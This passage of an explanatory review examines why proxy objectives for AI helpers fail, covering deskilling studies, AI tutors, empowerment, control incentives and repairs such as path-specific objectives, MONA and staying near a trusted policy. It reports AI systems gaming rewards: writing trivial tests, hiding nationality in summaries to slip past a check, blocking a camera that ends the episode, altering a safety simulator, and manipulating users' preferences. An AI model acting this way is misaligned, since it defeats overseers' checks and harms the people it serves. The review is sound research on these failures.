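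Colonoscopy allows a fairly direct test of whether help lowers competence, because doctors do the same procedure with and without software that marks possible polyps on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors. In the three months before their clinics introduced the software, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of procedures. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the procedures they did without the software. The study had no control group, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the fall.

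In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after use of such software. The table gives the share of procedures in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After |
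|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after using the software than before. The inexperienced doctors did better while using it, but there was no clear evidence that they had learned from it or lost skill. Three of the seven did 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase, so the results for that phase are quite uncertain.

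The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. Both results are consistent with a modest loss of skill, although the studies counted different growths. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

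However, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees taught with such software later did better on their own, but they looked back at the records of only six doctors.

### Tutors in classrooms

AI tutors are supposed to leave the work to the pupil. Two school trials reported in 2026 had very different results, with the larger gain in Sierra Leone. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on that trial of 1,763 pupils in 48 math classrooms. The researchers asked teachers to use a tutoring mode of Google's Gemini in half of their lessons for eight weeks, and this raised scores by 0.258 standard deviations. Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* equates this gain to 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress, which implies that pupils there normally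 gain 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations a year. It also reports that pupils were trying to understand the material in over 90% of conversations. Google makes the product and helped run the trial, though the team registered its plans in advance.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found much smaller gains in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two years. Pupils in daily remedial sessions used the practice site Khan Academy with an AI tutor set to coach them rather than give answers. They gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what pupils gain from the site without AI. Almost all of them tried the tutor, but the typical pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on a suggested prompt. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor is ready for a keen pupil, but "most students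 don't use it that way".

The two trials differ in country, product and supervision, so comparing them cannot show why one gain was so much larger. Setting up a tutor to coach is evidently not enough, since pupils mostly ignored Khan Academy's tutor, which was set up that way. In Sierra Leone, teachers built the AI into their lessons, which may be why pupils used it as intended.

A tutor can also hold back too much. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students in which the odds of students revising their work were about three times as high with direct feedback as with prompts that only asked them to reflect. In another trial, an AI gave 968 people extensive assessment and guidance but left them to practice empathic conversation themselves, and they improved by almost a full standard deviation.

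A helper that teaches well can score badly on the wrong measure of success. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* reports a trial with more than 6,000 middle-school pupils, in which those with AI support attempted fewer math questions but answered more of them correctly. A helper rewarded for the number of questions attempted would have learned not to give that kind of support.

### Stopping where the human's choice begins

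*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (ICML 2026) presents Empower, a method for making an assistant do less. Empower cuts an existing program at a random point and has a language model estimate the probability of the text that follows. The assistant then learns to write the longest stretch of that text whose total probability stays above 2^(−η), where the designer picks η. Suppose the next four words have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5. Their running products are 0.99, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.42. With η = 0.32, the threshold is 0.80, so the assistant learns to write three words and stop.

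The assistant's training is based on effective empowerment, which is low when an observer can predict what a person will do next. If the assistant writes the predictable parts, the person gets to the next real decision sooner. In simulations where a language model played the programmer, one assistant trained this way more than doubled the share of problems solved compared with the strongest alternative.

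Eighteen people then spent 15 minutes with an Empower assistant and 15 minutes with an ordinary model limited to short suggestions. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* reports that 78% would rather use Empower. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, against 6.2% for the other model, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted. But the Empower assistant made fewer suggestions (about 208 per person against 333), and they were about half as long, so people may have preferred it because it interrupted them less. The threshold was also loose. With η = 4, the training text could have a probability as low as one in sixteen, so the assistant's training was not limited to obvious completions.

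Nobody tested what the participants could do without the assistant afterwards, so the study does not show whether Empower protects skill. There is reason to doubt that it does, because beginners learn a programming language partly by writing the routine code that experts find tedious, and this assistant writes that code for them. Similarly, the woman's walk to the kitchen every morning is among her most predictable actions, so a robot that took over such actions would carry her there and leave her to decide what to have for breakfast.

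### Planning for the helper's own breakdown

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham suggest making a helper plan as if it might stop working at any step. They propose this for their own measure of human power, but the same assumption also changes what a success maximizer does.

Suppose the robot discounts the future by γ = 0.95 per week, which gives it a horizon of about 20 weeks. Carrying the woman is then worth 18.0 and letting her walk 16.6, so it carries her. Now add an assumed 5% chance each week that the robot breaks down for good, after which she has to walk with whatever skill she has left. The value of carrying her falls to 16.4, while letting her walk is still worth 16.6 because she doesn't need the robot to walk, so the robot lets her walk. Heitzig and Potham suggest a breakdown rate above 1 − γ, which is 5% here, so in this example their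 rule is just strict enough to stop the robot from carrying her.

A real robot would probably fail far less often, so the designer has to give it a false belief about itself. That belief will also affect its other decisions. A robot that expects to break down within months has a reason to rush anything only it can do, such as moving heavy furniture, even if waiting would be safer. It might also prepare for its own failure by ordering a second robot. She would then depend on two robots, and her success rate would stay high after a breakdown even if she never took a step.

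Heitzig and Potham also propose a version in which the helper might become corrupted and start working against people's power. This gives it a reason not to build anything it could use if corrupted. But that includes many useful things, even a door the robot can open for her, so a helper that takes the risk seriously may refuse to give a lot of ordinary help. They have not tested either version.

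### Rewarding what she can do alone

The most direct repair is to add unaided performance to the score:

score = total success + w · (her success alone at the end)

Over 20 weeks without discounting, carrying earns 18 + 0.06w and walking earns 15.6 + 0.94w. Walking is better once w exceeds about 2.7, which means the single test at the end must count as much as nearly three weeks of successful trips. Shortening the horizon no longer hides the damage, as long as the test comes after the damage has occurred.

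The test is a new proxy, and the helper can raise scores on it without making the patient more competent. If the designer always tests the walk from bed to kitchen, the helper can drill that route and neglect the stairs. It can also clear the hall on the day of the test. If the designer rewards improvement instead of the final level, lowering the first score helps as much as raising the last one, so the helper gains if the patient is tired during the first test. If the designer averages over many patients, the helper gains when the weakest ones skip the test. Uneven exclusions probably inflated the gap in the first experiment by Liu and colleagues, even though nobody was trying to exploit them.

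Some of this could be prevented if someone other than the helper chose the date and the task, and tested her after a delay and on routes she has not practiced. Fan proposes something similar for chatbots: linking consenting users' records to independent tests of what they can do alone. That would at least show whether the reward measures a skill.

Measuring what a person can do unaided would not show whether they want the skill. A man with a progressive illness may prefer to be carried to save his strength for playing with his grandchildren, but a helper rewarded for his unaided walking would make him practice anyway. If the designer rewards only the skills a person asks to keep, the helper gains by persuading people to ask for skills they have nearly mastered and not to ask for ones that would take a year to learn.

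## Is control over the person helped the common root?

A helper that earns reward for teaching people the skills they ask for can gain by changing what they ask for. In the same way, a recommender gained by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and a robot kept up its success rate while a woman's legs grew weaker. These cases suggest that care proxies fail because the helper has power over the person it is supposed to serve. The argument runs like this:

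1. Every care proxy depends on facts about the person.
2. The helper can change those facts.
3. Strong optimization finds the cheapest route to a high score.
4. The cheapest route is often to change the person instead of serving her.
5. So strong optimization of a care proxy often changes the person instead of serving her.

Designers would have one thing to guard against if a helper's control over the person it helps explained every failure. But if it explains only some, a helper with no power to change anyone could still go wrong.

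### What the helper can change

Most care proxies depend on facts about the person, such as where she can go, what she does and how she rates the helper. Inequity aversion instead depends on the gap between people, which the helper can narrow without changing anything about the person it is helping. Du and colleagues' steerability bonus didn't depend on the pilot either, but the copilot hovered when the bonus was weighted too heavily.

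The claim that the helper can change facts about the person is true, but it lumps together very different kinds of change. In the case of the woman relearning to walk, the robot can change:

- her *circumstances*, by unlocking a door
- her *abilities*, by carrying her until her legs weaken
- her *beliefs*, by telling her that the floor is wet
- her *preferences*, by getting her to enjoy staying in bed
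- the *evidence* about her, by asking how she feels only on good days

A robot that couldn't change the circumstances of the person it helps would be useless to her, so that power is not by itself a sign of danger. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, 2022) offer a way to identify the dangerous kinds. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is both *subtle* (it is hard to specify what the agent should want for it) and *manipulable* (deliberate action can easily do harm). Their main example is a person's political beliefs. A locked door is usually not delicate, because it is easy to specify that she wants it open.

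Farquhar and colleagues add that some delicate things are *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to damage them. They compare these to a puzzle box, which can be taken apart by pressing the right spots but survives use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable. Leg strength is less so because it fades with disuse, even if nobody intends it to.

### Control incentives in a diagram

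*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) formalizes the argument using *causal influence diagrams*. These contain one node for the agent's decision, one or more for the utility the agent maximizes, and others for the other relevant variables. An arrow means that one node directly affects another. In the paper's diagram of a news feed, the choice of posts affects clicks both directly and through the user's opinions.

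An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable X if the effect of its decision on X, taken alone, makes a difference to its utility. Formally, for every best policy there is some decision d such that

E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U]

U_{X_d} is the utility the agent would get if X took the value it would have had under decision d, while the agent's actual decision stayed the same. Suppose the best policy is to show political posts, and the user clicks on 70% of them. If she saw the same posts but held the opinions she would have had after a week of apolitical posts, she would click on 50%. The feed therefore has a control incentive over her opinions. It has none over the opinions she held before she joined, because although those would be worth controlling, the feed's decision comes too late to affect them.

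Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive over X exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility. "Allows" means that the incentive exists for some choice of numbers in the diagram, but not necessarily all. Any care proxy that depends on something the helper can change has such a path. Armstrong and colleagues use the same kind of graph to describe learning, and in their graph a path leads from the learner's policy to the reward function that will score it exactly when the learner can influence the learning process.

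However, useful help follows the same pattern. When the robot clears the hall, its decision affects where the woman can walk, and that affects its score. The diagram can separate help from manipulation only after someone marks which nodes are delicate. Everitt and colleagues also point out that their criteria can't compare the strength of different incentives, so a diagram can't show that changing the person is the easiest way to raise the score.

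Harm doesn't require a control incentive. Suppose the robot always carries the woman and succeeds 90% of the time, however strong she is. Her strength doesn't affect its score, so it has no control incentive over her strength, but she still grows weaker. A robot that does best by letting her walk does have a control incentive over her strength, because its score rises when she gets stronger, and here the incentive protects her.

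### When changing the person is cheapest

Suppose clearing the hall adds 10 points to the robot's success rate and takes effort equivalent to 2 points. Talking the woman out of going on bad days adds 30 points. If the robot has time for only one, it will talk her out of her trips if that takes less than 22 points of effort, and clear the hall if it takes more. The effort needed depends on the person and the method of persuasion. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, for example, one open conversation changed people's views far more than eight weeks of occasional covert argument.

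Strong optimization makes the helper better at finding easy ways to change people, but also better at finding easy ways to serve them or exploit traits they already have. For instance, the feed on X raised engagement by showing people posts they wanted to argue with. So the premise that changing the person is often the easiest route needs evidence for each proxy and setting.

### Taking the control away

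Another way to test the argument is to imagine the helper without some or all of its control over the person and see which failures remain. The table does this for a helper that cannot affect the person at all, and for one that can change her circumstances but not her abilities, beliefs or preferences, or the evidence about them. The last column covers a rival explanation, that the failures occur because the score leaves out something valuable.

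| Failure | Helper cannot affect her at all | Helper can change only her circumstances | Score leaves out something valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to commitment | Disappears | Remains | Yes, if empowerment is the whole score |
| Reward for indecision | Disappears | Remains | Yes |
| Misread goal | Remains, without hurting her | Remains | Only if her goal is not on the list |
| Rigged learning | Disappears | Disappears | No |
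| Changed preferences | Disappears | Disappears | In part |
| Divisive posts and flattery | Disappears | Remains | Yes |
| Harm to bystanders | Disappears | Remains | Yes |
| Levelling down | Remains | Remains | No |
| Misleading advice for an influence reward | Disappears | Disappears | Yes |
| Dependence | Disappears | Disappears | Yes |

Levelling down can still happen when the helper has no control over the woman at all. If the helper can't open more rooms to her, it can narrow the gap only by locking some of her husband's. It can also still misread her goal. If it has left the garden door off its list, it will conclude that she wants the kitchen, though it can't do anything to her as a result.

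The other eight failures disappear when the helper can't affect the person, but that proves little, because such a helper can't help her either. Letting the helper keep its power over her circumstances is more informative.

Resistance to commitment then remains, because it works through her options. The helper can keep her in the hall with eight doors by blocking the door she tries, without changing what she wants. The reward for indecision remains too, because the helper can make her less decided by locking a door. When the woman is 90% sure of one door, her effective empowerment is only 0.75 bits. If the helper locks that door without saying anything to her, and she then picks evenly among the seven that are left, her effective empowerment rises to log₂ 7 = 2.8 bits.

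Divisive posts and flattery also remain if we count what appears on a person's screen as part of her circumstances, because both exploit reactions she already has. The evidence on bystanders is the most direct, because *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* reports a test close to this one. The simulated user and bystander followed fixed policies, so the helpers could not change anyone's preferences or skills, yet they often disempowered the bystander.

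Four of the failures disappear if the AI can't change the person's preferences, strength or beliefs. Bob can't become a conspiracy theorist if his preferences stay the same. Carrying the woman does no lasting harm if being carried doesn't weaken her. Pointing her to the wet route achieves nothing if her beliefs can't change. The robot could still get an influence reward for standing in her way, though, since that changes what she does.

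Rigged learning does not fit this explanation neatly. The child who wanted an easy career chose which parent to ask, without changing either of them. Protecting people's minds would not have prevented this, so the failure disappears only because the test also stops the learner from influencing the evidence.

Four of the ten failures therefore require control over the person herself, not just her circumstances. Dependence, one of the four, fits the argument poorly because the robot gains nothing from her weakness.

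### What the score leaves out

The main rival explanation is that a proxy covers only part of what matters, and optimization sacrifices the rest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a formal version, in which every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value if optimization settles on a final state. Their theorem assumes that the proxy rises with each attribute it covers.

To prove this, suppose the robot reached a final state with an omitted attribute still above its minimum. It could then increase its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts toward the score, so the state could not have been final.

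One of their examples is a recommender whose designers care equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, and no value can fall below 0. Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 3 and diversity and well-being start at 6, for a total of 18. If the proxy covers only revenue and engagement quality, the system may pass through a state where all four are at 5, for a total of 20, the best possible. But it ends with revenue and engagement quality at 7.07 each and the other two at 0, for a total of 14.1.

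Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The result also requires, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition is too weak to guarantee a loss when the omitted attribute has little room to fall. In his example, happiness and beauty both start at 2. Optimizing a proxy that counts only happiness raises happiness to 4.25 and lowers beauty to 0, so the total rises from 4 to 4.25. He also argues that the condition is too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a floor, and proxies can surely fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

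Neth proposes *Actual Balance* instead. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every possible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present. When it holds, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves things worse than doing nothing. For the robot that carries the woman, the condition depends on whether a life without any strength in her legs would be worse than her life now, however many trips the robot completed. It probably would be for her, but it might not be for the man who would rather save his strength for his grandchildren.

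What an objective leaves out explains several failures that control over the person does not. A helper that serves only the user leaves out the bystander, and an engagement score leaves out whether people are glad they saw a post. Omission also explains dependence and misleading advice, where the scores leave out the woman's skill and whether the advice benefits her. It only partly explains changed preferences. Adding up Bob's ratings as he gives them leaves out what the original Bob would think of the later steps, but any other choice of ratings also leaves out some version of Bob, unless every version has to agree.

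Omission does not explain levelling down. The score includes both people's payoffs, but it penalizes the gap between them so heavily that it falls when the richer person gains. The theorem covers only scores that rise when anything they include increases. Neth notes that a proxy can include every feature and still combine them in the wrong way. Omission also does not explain rigged learning, where the score includes both careers and the child picks which one counts.

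Omission and control are compatible explanations, because an omitted attribute is at risk only if the helper can affect it. The theorem assumes the helper has this power, but over the world in general, not over the person's mind or body.

### Means treated as ends

Resistance to commitment has a more specific explanation. Options are valuable mostly as a means to something else, but empowerment rewards them as if they were the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a three-state model to show how badly this can go. In the model, an agent waits in an ordinary state, passes through an unpleasant means state to reach a goal state, and then returns to the ordinary state.

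Suppose the wait takes 100 steps on average, the means is worth −1 and the goal is worth 100. An agent that keeps going earns 99 every 102 steps, or 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer wrongly scores the means at 1. Staying there forever then scores 1 per step, while going on to the goal scores 101 every 102 steps, or 0.99 per step. The agent therefore stays at the means and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible.

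Marklund and colleagues expect this failure when a very good state is hard to return to and a useful but unrewarding one is easy to stay in. The hall with eight doors has both features. Their theorem doesn't strictly apply to the hall, because empowerment is not a blend of reward and future value in their sense, but the trade-off is the same. The person's preferences never change in either case.

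The explanation also extends to goal inference. A helper can mistake the means for the goal if people judge each step by what they expect to follow from it, but the helper assumes they judge only the step itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that one standard learning method makes this mistake when people compare single steps. For example, a woman who chooses painful exercises over rest because she wants to walk again could end up with a helper that keeps her exercising and never lets her go home.

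### The case against a common root

Another possibility is that these failures have no common root. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023) examines whether proxy failures in fields from economics to ecology share a mechanism or only resemble each other. It proposes a common mechanism, in which selecting for an imperfect measure creates pressure that makes the measure worse.

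*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similarly general result for any fixed objective that scores outcomes. In the simplest version of its model, each outcome is safe with a small probability, independently of the others, and a capable agent can reach only a small share of outcomes. The designer doesn't know in advance which ones the agent can reach, so the objective has to rank safe outcomes highly across a huge number of possible situations. If 1% of outcomes are safe, the agent can reach one in a million of all outcomes, and its final outcome must be safe at least half the time, the objective has to contain at least 2.3 million bits of information about what the designer wants.

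That is about 290 kilobytes, but Marklund and colleagues expect real cases to need far more. Describing one safe future for a coding agent might take terabytes, and the designer might need millions or billions of such futures. These figures are guesses, and their model assumes that knowing one outcome is good gives no information about the others. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by grouping similar outcomes.

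Nobody's preferences change in this model. In one of its examples, an agent that runs an electricity grid earns reward for keeping outages rare. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds and then alters the simulator that would have revealed the danger. An agent that acted randomly would be harmless because it would lack the skill to do this, and a moderately capable one could even be useful. The common factor is a capable agent with power over outcomes and an objective that ranks some of them wrongly.

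This description fits most of the failures here, but it is too general to guide a repair. A designer who knows only that the score ranks some outcomes wrongly can't tell whether to lower an inequality penalty, add a bystander or protect the evidence. The failures have several causes when described in enough detail to choose a repair.

### Influence that people need

Where control over the person does cause the failure, the obvious response is to remove all of the helper's influence on her. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) proves a result that shows what would be lost by doing so. The paper defines an agent's *plasticity* as the information that passes from its observations to its actions. At each step, this is how much the observations so far reduce uncertainty about the agent's next action, beyond what its past actions already reveal. Empowerment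 is the same quantity in the other direction, from actions to observations.

An agent's plasticity therefore equals the empowerment its surroundings have over it. If Alice and Bob play poker and see only each other's moves, Alice's power to affect what Bob does equals Bob's capacity to respond to her. With more chips, she can make a wider range of bets, which gives him more to respond to.

Suppose that each morning one of two routes to the kitchen, at random, is dry and the other is wet, and the woman always takes the one the robot points to. Her plasticity is 1 bit per trip, and so is her surroundings' power over her. If she ignores the robot, both are zero, and the robot can neither mislead her nor warn her about the wet floor. If she follows the robot and it always points to the wet route, both are still 1 bit, so a limit on bits would block warnings and tricks equally.

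Abel and colleagues also prove that an agent's plasticity and empowerment limit each other. Over the same period, their sum can't exceed roughly the number of steps times the number of bits the agent can send or receive per step, whichever is smaller. With two possible signals and two possible actions, the limit is about 1 bit per step. A woman who uses all of it to follow the robot can't influence what the robot does next.

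This seems to support the idea that influence on a person comes at the expense of her own power, but the conflict is limited. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, Hadi reports Abel's explanation that the conflict arises only near the bound. An agent with little plasticity and little empowerment can gain either without losing the other. The bound also applies to a single period, so a person can spend a month mostly responding to a teacher and later have far more power than she would have had without the lessons. In the discussion after Abel's talk, the psychologist Alison Gopnik described childhood as a time of high plasticity and low empowerment, and a caregiver as someone who tries to maximize another's empowerment over the long run. A caregiver needs some influence on the child to do this.

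The measure can also miss harmful influence. In completely predictable surroundings, everyone's plasticity is zero, because observations add no information beyond what past actions reveal. If the robot told the woman to stay in bed every morning, and nothing else around her varied, it might permanently stop her from walking while its measured influence stayed at zero. Abel and colleagues suggest measuring effects on an agent's memory or beliefs instead of its actions, which could avoid this problem.

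Persuading someone with reasons changes their beliefs, and sometimes their preferences, so a ban on all such changes would prevent it. Ignoring changes that happen anyway is no better. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that serves the preferences its user, Charlie, had at the start. If he endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought then, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. A good therapist would give Charlie reasons to reconsider and leave him free to reject those reasons. To allow this but rule out manipulation, a designer has to judge how the influence works and whether Charlie can resist it. Neither the control incentive nor the number of bits measures these things.

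## Does a repair for one objective work for the others?

If care proxies fail for a shared reason, a repair for one should help with the others, but repairs tailored to one proxy mostly don't. Joint empowerment protects a bystander, but a helper that maximizes two people's options can raise its score by keeping both from making commitments. Planning for the helper's own breakdown keeps the woman walking, but a feed that plans for its own imminent shutdown gains more from clickbait. Some repairs are more general because they change how a helper optimizes a score, whatever the score measures.

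### No credit for changing the person

A *path-specific objective* lets the helper affect a delicate part of the world but gives it no credit for reward gained that way. The designer marks the delicate part, Z, and picks a default action, ā. The helper then scores each action a by

U(a, Z_ā)

This is the reward that a would bring if Z developed as it would have under ā.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path leads to a melted cone worth 1, and the short path leads to a good one worth 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. If the designer marks the person's position as delicate, the agent scores every plan as if the person were still on the path. Pushing the person then gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way. If the person falls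 in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, because the objective allows it to respond to changes it didn't seek.

The same method stops the household robot from talking the woman out of her trips. Suppose she plans ten trips a week and fails on the four that fall on bad days. If the robot talks her out of those four, she completes all six of the trips she still plans, and the robot gets a perfect score. If it is instead scored on the ten trips she would have planned, it gets only six out of ten, and it can get seven by clearing the hall. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent with such an objective has no control incentive over the delicate part. Uninfluenceable learning is a special case in which the delicate part is the reward function the learner ends up with.

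How well the method works for other failures depends on what the designer marks:

- Marking the husband's position removes the reward for freezing him, which pays only by keeping him out of his wife's way. It doesn't stop the helper from pushing a cabinet against his door, because that harm is a side effect.
- Marking the number of rooms he can reach removes the reward for locking them.
- Marking the woman's position removes the reward for keeping her in the hall with eight doors, since the helper has to count her options as if she had already gone through one. But if the helper's reward is her success rate, the same mark cancels the credit for steadying her on the way to the kitchen.
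- Marking her leg strength makes dependence worse. Over 100 weeks, walking earned more than carrying only because practice made her stronger. Without credit for that, the robot compares a 90% success rate with 50% and carries her.

So the method is general, but each proxy needs its own mark, and a mark that repairs one can damage another.

**Choosing the baseline.** The designer also has to specify how the delicate part would have developed. Suppose a user clicks on 55% of sports posts and 50% of political ones. An upcoming election alone would raise the political figure to 60%, and a feed that pushed politics would raise it to 80%. If the designer freezes her preferences as they are today, the feed shows sports, although she will soon prefer politics. If the designer simulates a feed that doesn't push anything, the new feed shows politics, because she would click on 60% of those posts. If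 the default is last year's feed, which already pushed politics, the new feed gets credit for the full 80%. Simulation requires a good model of the user, because experiments alone generally can't identify these effects over more than one step.

Farquhar and colleagues tested three baselines in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site. One froze users' preferences, one assumed that each user would come to like their favorite topic slightly more, and one simulated a feed that picked topics at random. All three slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with little loss of accuracy. But preferences kept drifting, as they did even with random recommendations, so the system still influenced users after the reward for doing so was removed.

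### Short horizons with foresighted approval

A helper that counts only immediate reward has no reason to spend weeks changing someone, but it also has no reason to let her practice. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the benefit of a short horizon without that cost. Their agent maximizes

immediate reward + approval

where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Suppose that carrying the woman for a week earns 0.9 and letting her walk earns 0.5. A therapist who expects practice to pay off adds 0.6 for walking, which brings it to 1.1. The robot lets her walk, although it looks only one week ahead.

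The paper proves that when such an agent chooses an action, it has a control incentive over its current state, reward and approval, but not over later ones. It also compares this training with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both.

In the first experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning reward for valid tests and for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests. The short-horizon model earned less reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests. This setup is close to riggable learning, since the model influences the standard used to judge it.

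In the second, a model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided each application from its summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. Ordinary training led the model to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The short-horizon model didn't do this.

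In the third, a simulated robot earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the game after the first box. With a long enough horizon, the robot blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both in. It pushed in only one box, as intended, when the horizon was one step.

The approval must not depend on what happens. When the researchers based approval on the loan decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the hidden signals returned. The overseer therefore has to judge plans by whether they look sensible in advance, which also rules out good plans that nobody understands.

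The method doesn't help when the harm takes a single step. Flattery is the paper's example, and the button that empties a richer neighbor's room is another. The agent can also still gain by impressing the overseer. The short horizon does help with resistance to commitment. In the hall with eight doors, if the helper counts only the next step instead of 100, the weight on empowerment at which it starts blocking the door rises from 1/30 to 10/3.

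### Optimizing less hard

If strong optimization causes these failures, weaker optimization might reduce them for every proxy at once. *Soft maximization* makes higher-scoring actions more likely instead of always choosing the best one. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, the helper picks each action with probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the action's score in bits and β sets how hard it maximizes. Heitzig and Potham keep β finite because full maximization might push the aspects of power that their measure misses to bad extremes. They argue for this choice but give no bound on the harm.

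Softness protects people only when most of the alternatives are harmless. Suppose 1,000 sound plans score 5 bits each, and one harmful plan scores 6 because of a 1-bit error in the measure. A full maximizer always picks the harmful plan. The helper picks it 51% of the time with β = 10, and only 0.2% of the time with β = 1. If the error is 2 bits, the helper with β = 10 picks the harmful plan 99.9% of the time. If the plan that scores 6 really is the best one, the helper with β = 1 still picks it only 0.2% of the time.

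**Staying near a trusted policy.** A designer can make sure of harmless alternatives by starting from behavior that people already accept. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call a proxy *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is r, above zero, across the situations and actions that a trusted policy produces. They then prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) · √χ²)

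Both gains are measured relative to the trusted policy, in standard deviations. χ² is the helper's probability of taking an action divided by the trusted policy's, averaged over the actions the helper takes, minus 1.

Suppose r is 0.8, so √(1 − r²) is 0.6. If χ² is 1 and the proxy rises by 0.9, the true reward rises by at least 0.38. Now suppose therapists carry the woman on one trip in 50, and the helper carries her on every trip. Then χ² is 49, and the proxy would have to rise by more than 4.2 to guarantee any benefit. Raising her success rate from about 50% to 100% raises the proxy by only about 1, so a benefit isn't guaranteed.

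Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the worst case exactly:

true gain ≥ r · (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

When the proxy gain is positive, the two bounds turn positive at the same point, so the new bound doesn't guarantee improvement in any additional cases. But it describes the possible losses more accurately, and policies trained on it had better worst-case results in all five of the paper's environments.

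Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments include a failure much like harm to bystanders. A program controlled some of the cars in simulated traffic and earned reward for average speed, while the true reward was based on everyone's commute time. With no limit on how far the program could depart from ordinary driving, its cars blocked an on-ramp to keep highway traffic flowing, and the drivers on the ramp waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from −2.28 under ordinary driving to −57.38. When the program had to stay near ordinary driving, the true reward rose to −1.15.

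Another of their simulations resembles slow dependence. A program that gave insulin to diabetic patients earned reward partly for saving money. Giving slightly less insulin each time barely changed its actions, but eventually took patients' blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Limiting how far its actions could differ from the trusted policy's gave a true reward of about −73, no better than the trusted policy's −72.6. Limiting how far the situations it reached could differ from those the trusted policy reached gave −47.6. A designer who wants to prevent dependence should therefore compare how strong patients become, not just how often the robot carries them on a given day.

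The guarantee requires that the helper never do anything the trusted policy never does. It also requires a value for r, which a designer can't measure without some access to the true reward. And it assumes there is one true reward, but Bob's original self and his conspiracy-theorist self disagree about what it is. The limit can also prevent much of the possible improvement. In a pandemic simulation, the best version raised the true reward from −12.26 to −10.24, while training on the true reward reached −2.65.

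### Mixing empowerment with goal inference

A helper might use goal inference when a person's goal is clear and empowerment, which doesn't need a known goal, when it isn't. Du and colleagues noted that switching to empowerment would have freed the people whom goal inference left stuck, and suggested combining the two as future work. Heitzig and Potham suggest weighting each possible goal in their power measure by how likely the person is to have it. A helper that learned those weights quickly would act like an ordinary assistant, while one that learned slowly would mostly keep the person's options open.

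*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) gets a similar effect without measuring empowerment, by minimizing the expected effort over all the goals the person may have. If the woman is 60% likely to want the kitchen and 40% likely to want the bathroom, opening the kitchen door might save her three steps on the way to the kitchen, or 1.8 on average. Clearing the hall might save two steps on either route, so the helper clears the hall. This avoids acting on one uncertain guess, which *NOPA* (2023) warns can lead a helper to undo goals that the person has already completed. The method still fails if her true goal isn't among the candidates.

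**When the mix prevents hovering.** Let p be the copilot's confidence that the pilot wants to land at a particular site, and let its score be

p · (reward for landing) + (1 − p) · (bits of empowerment)

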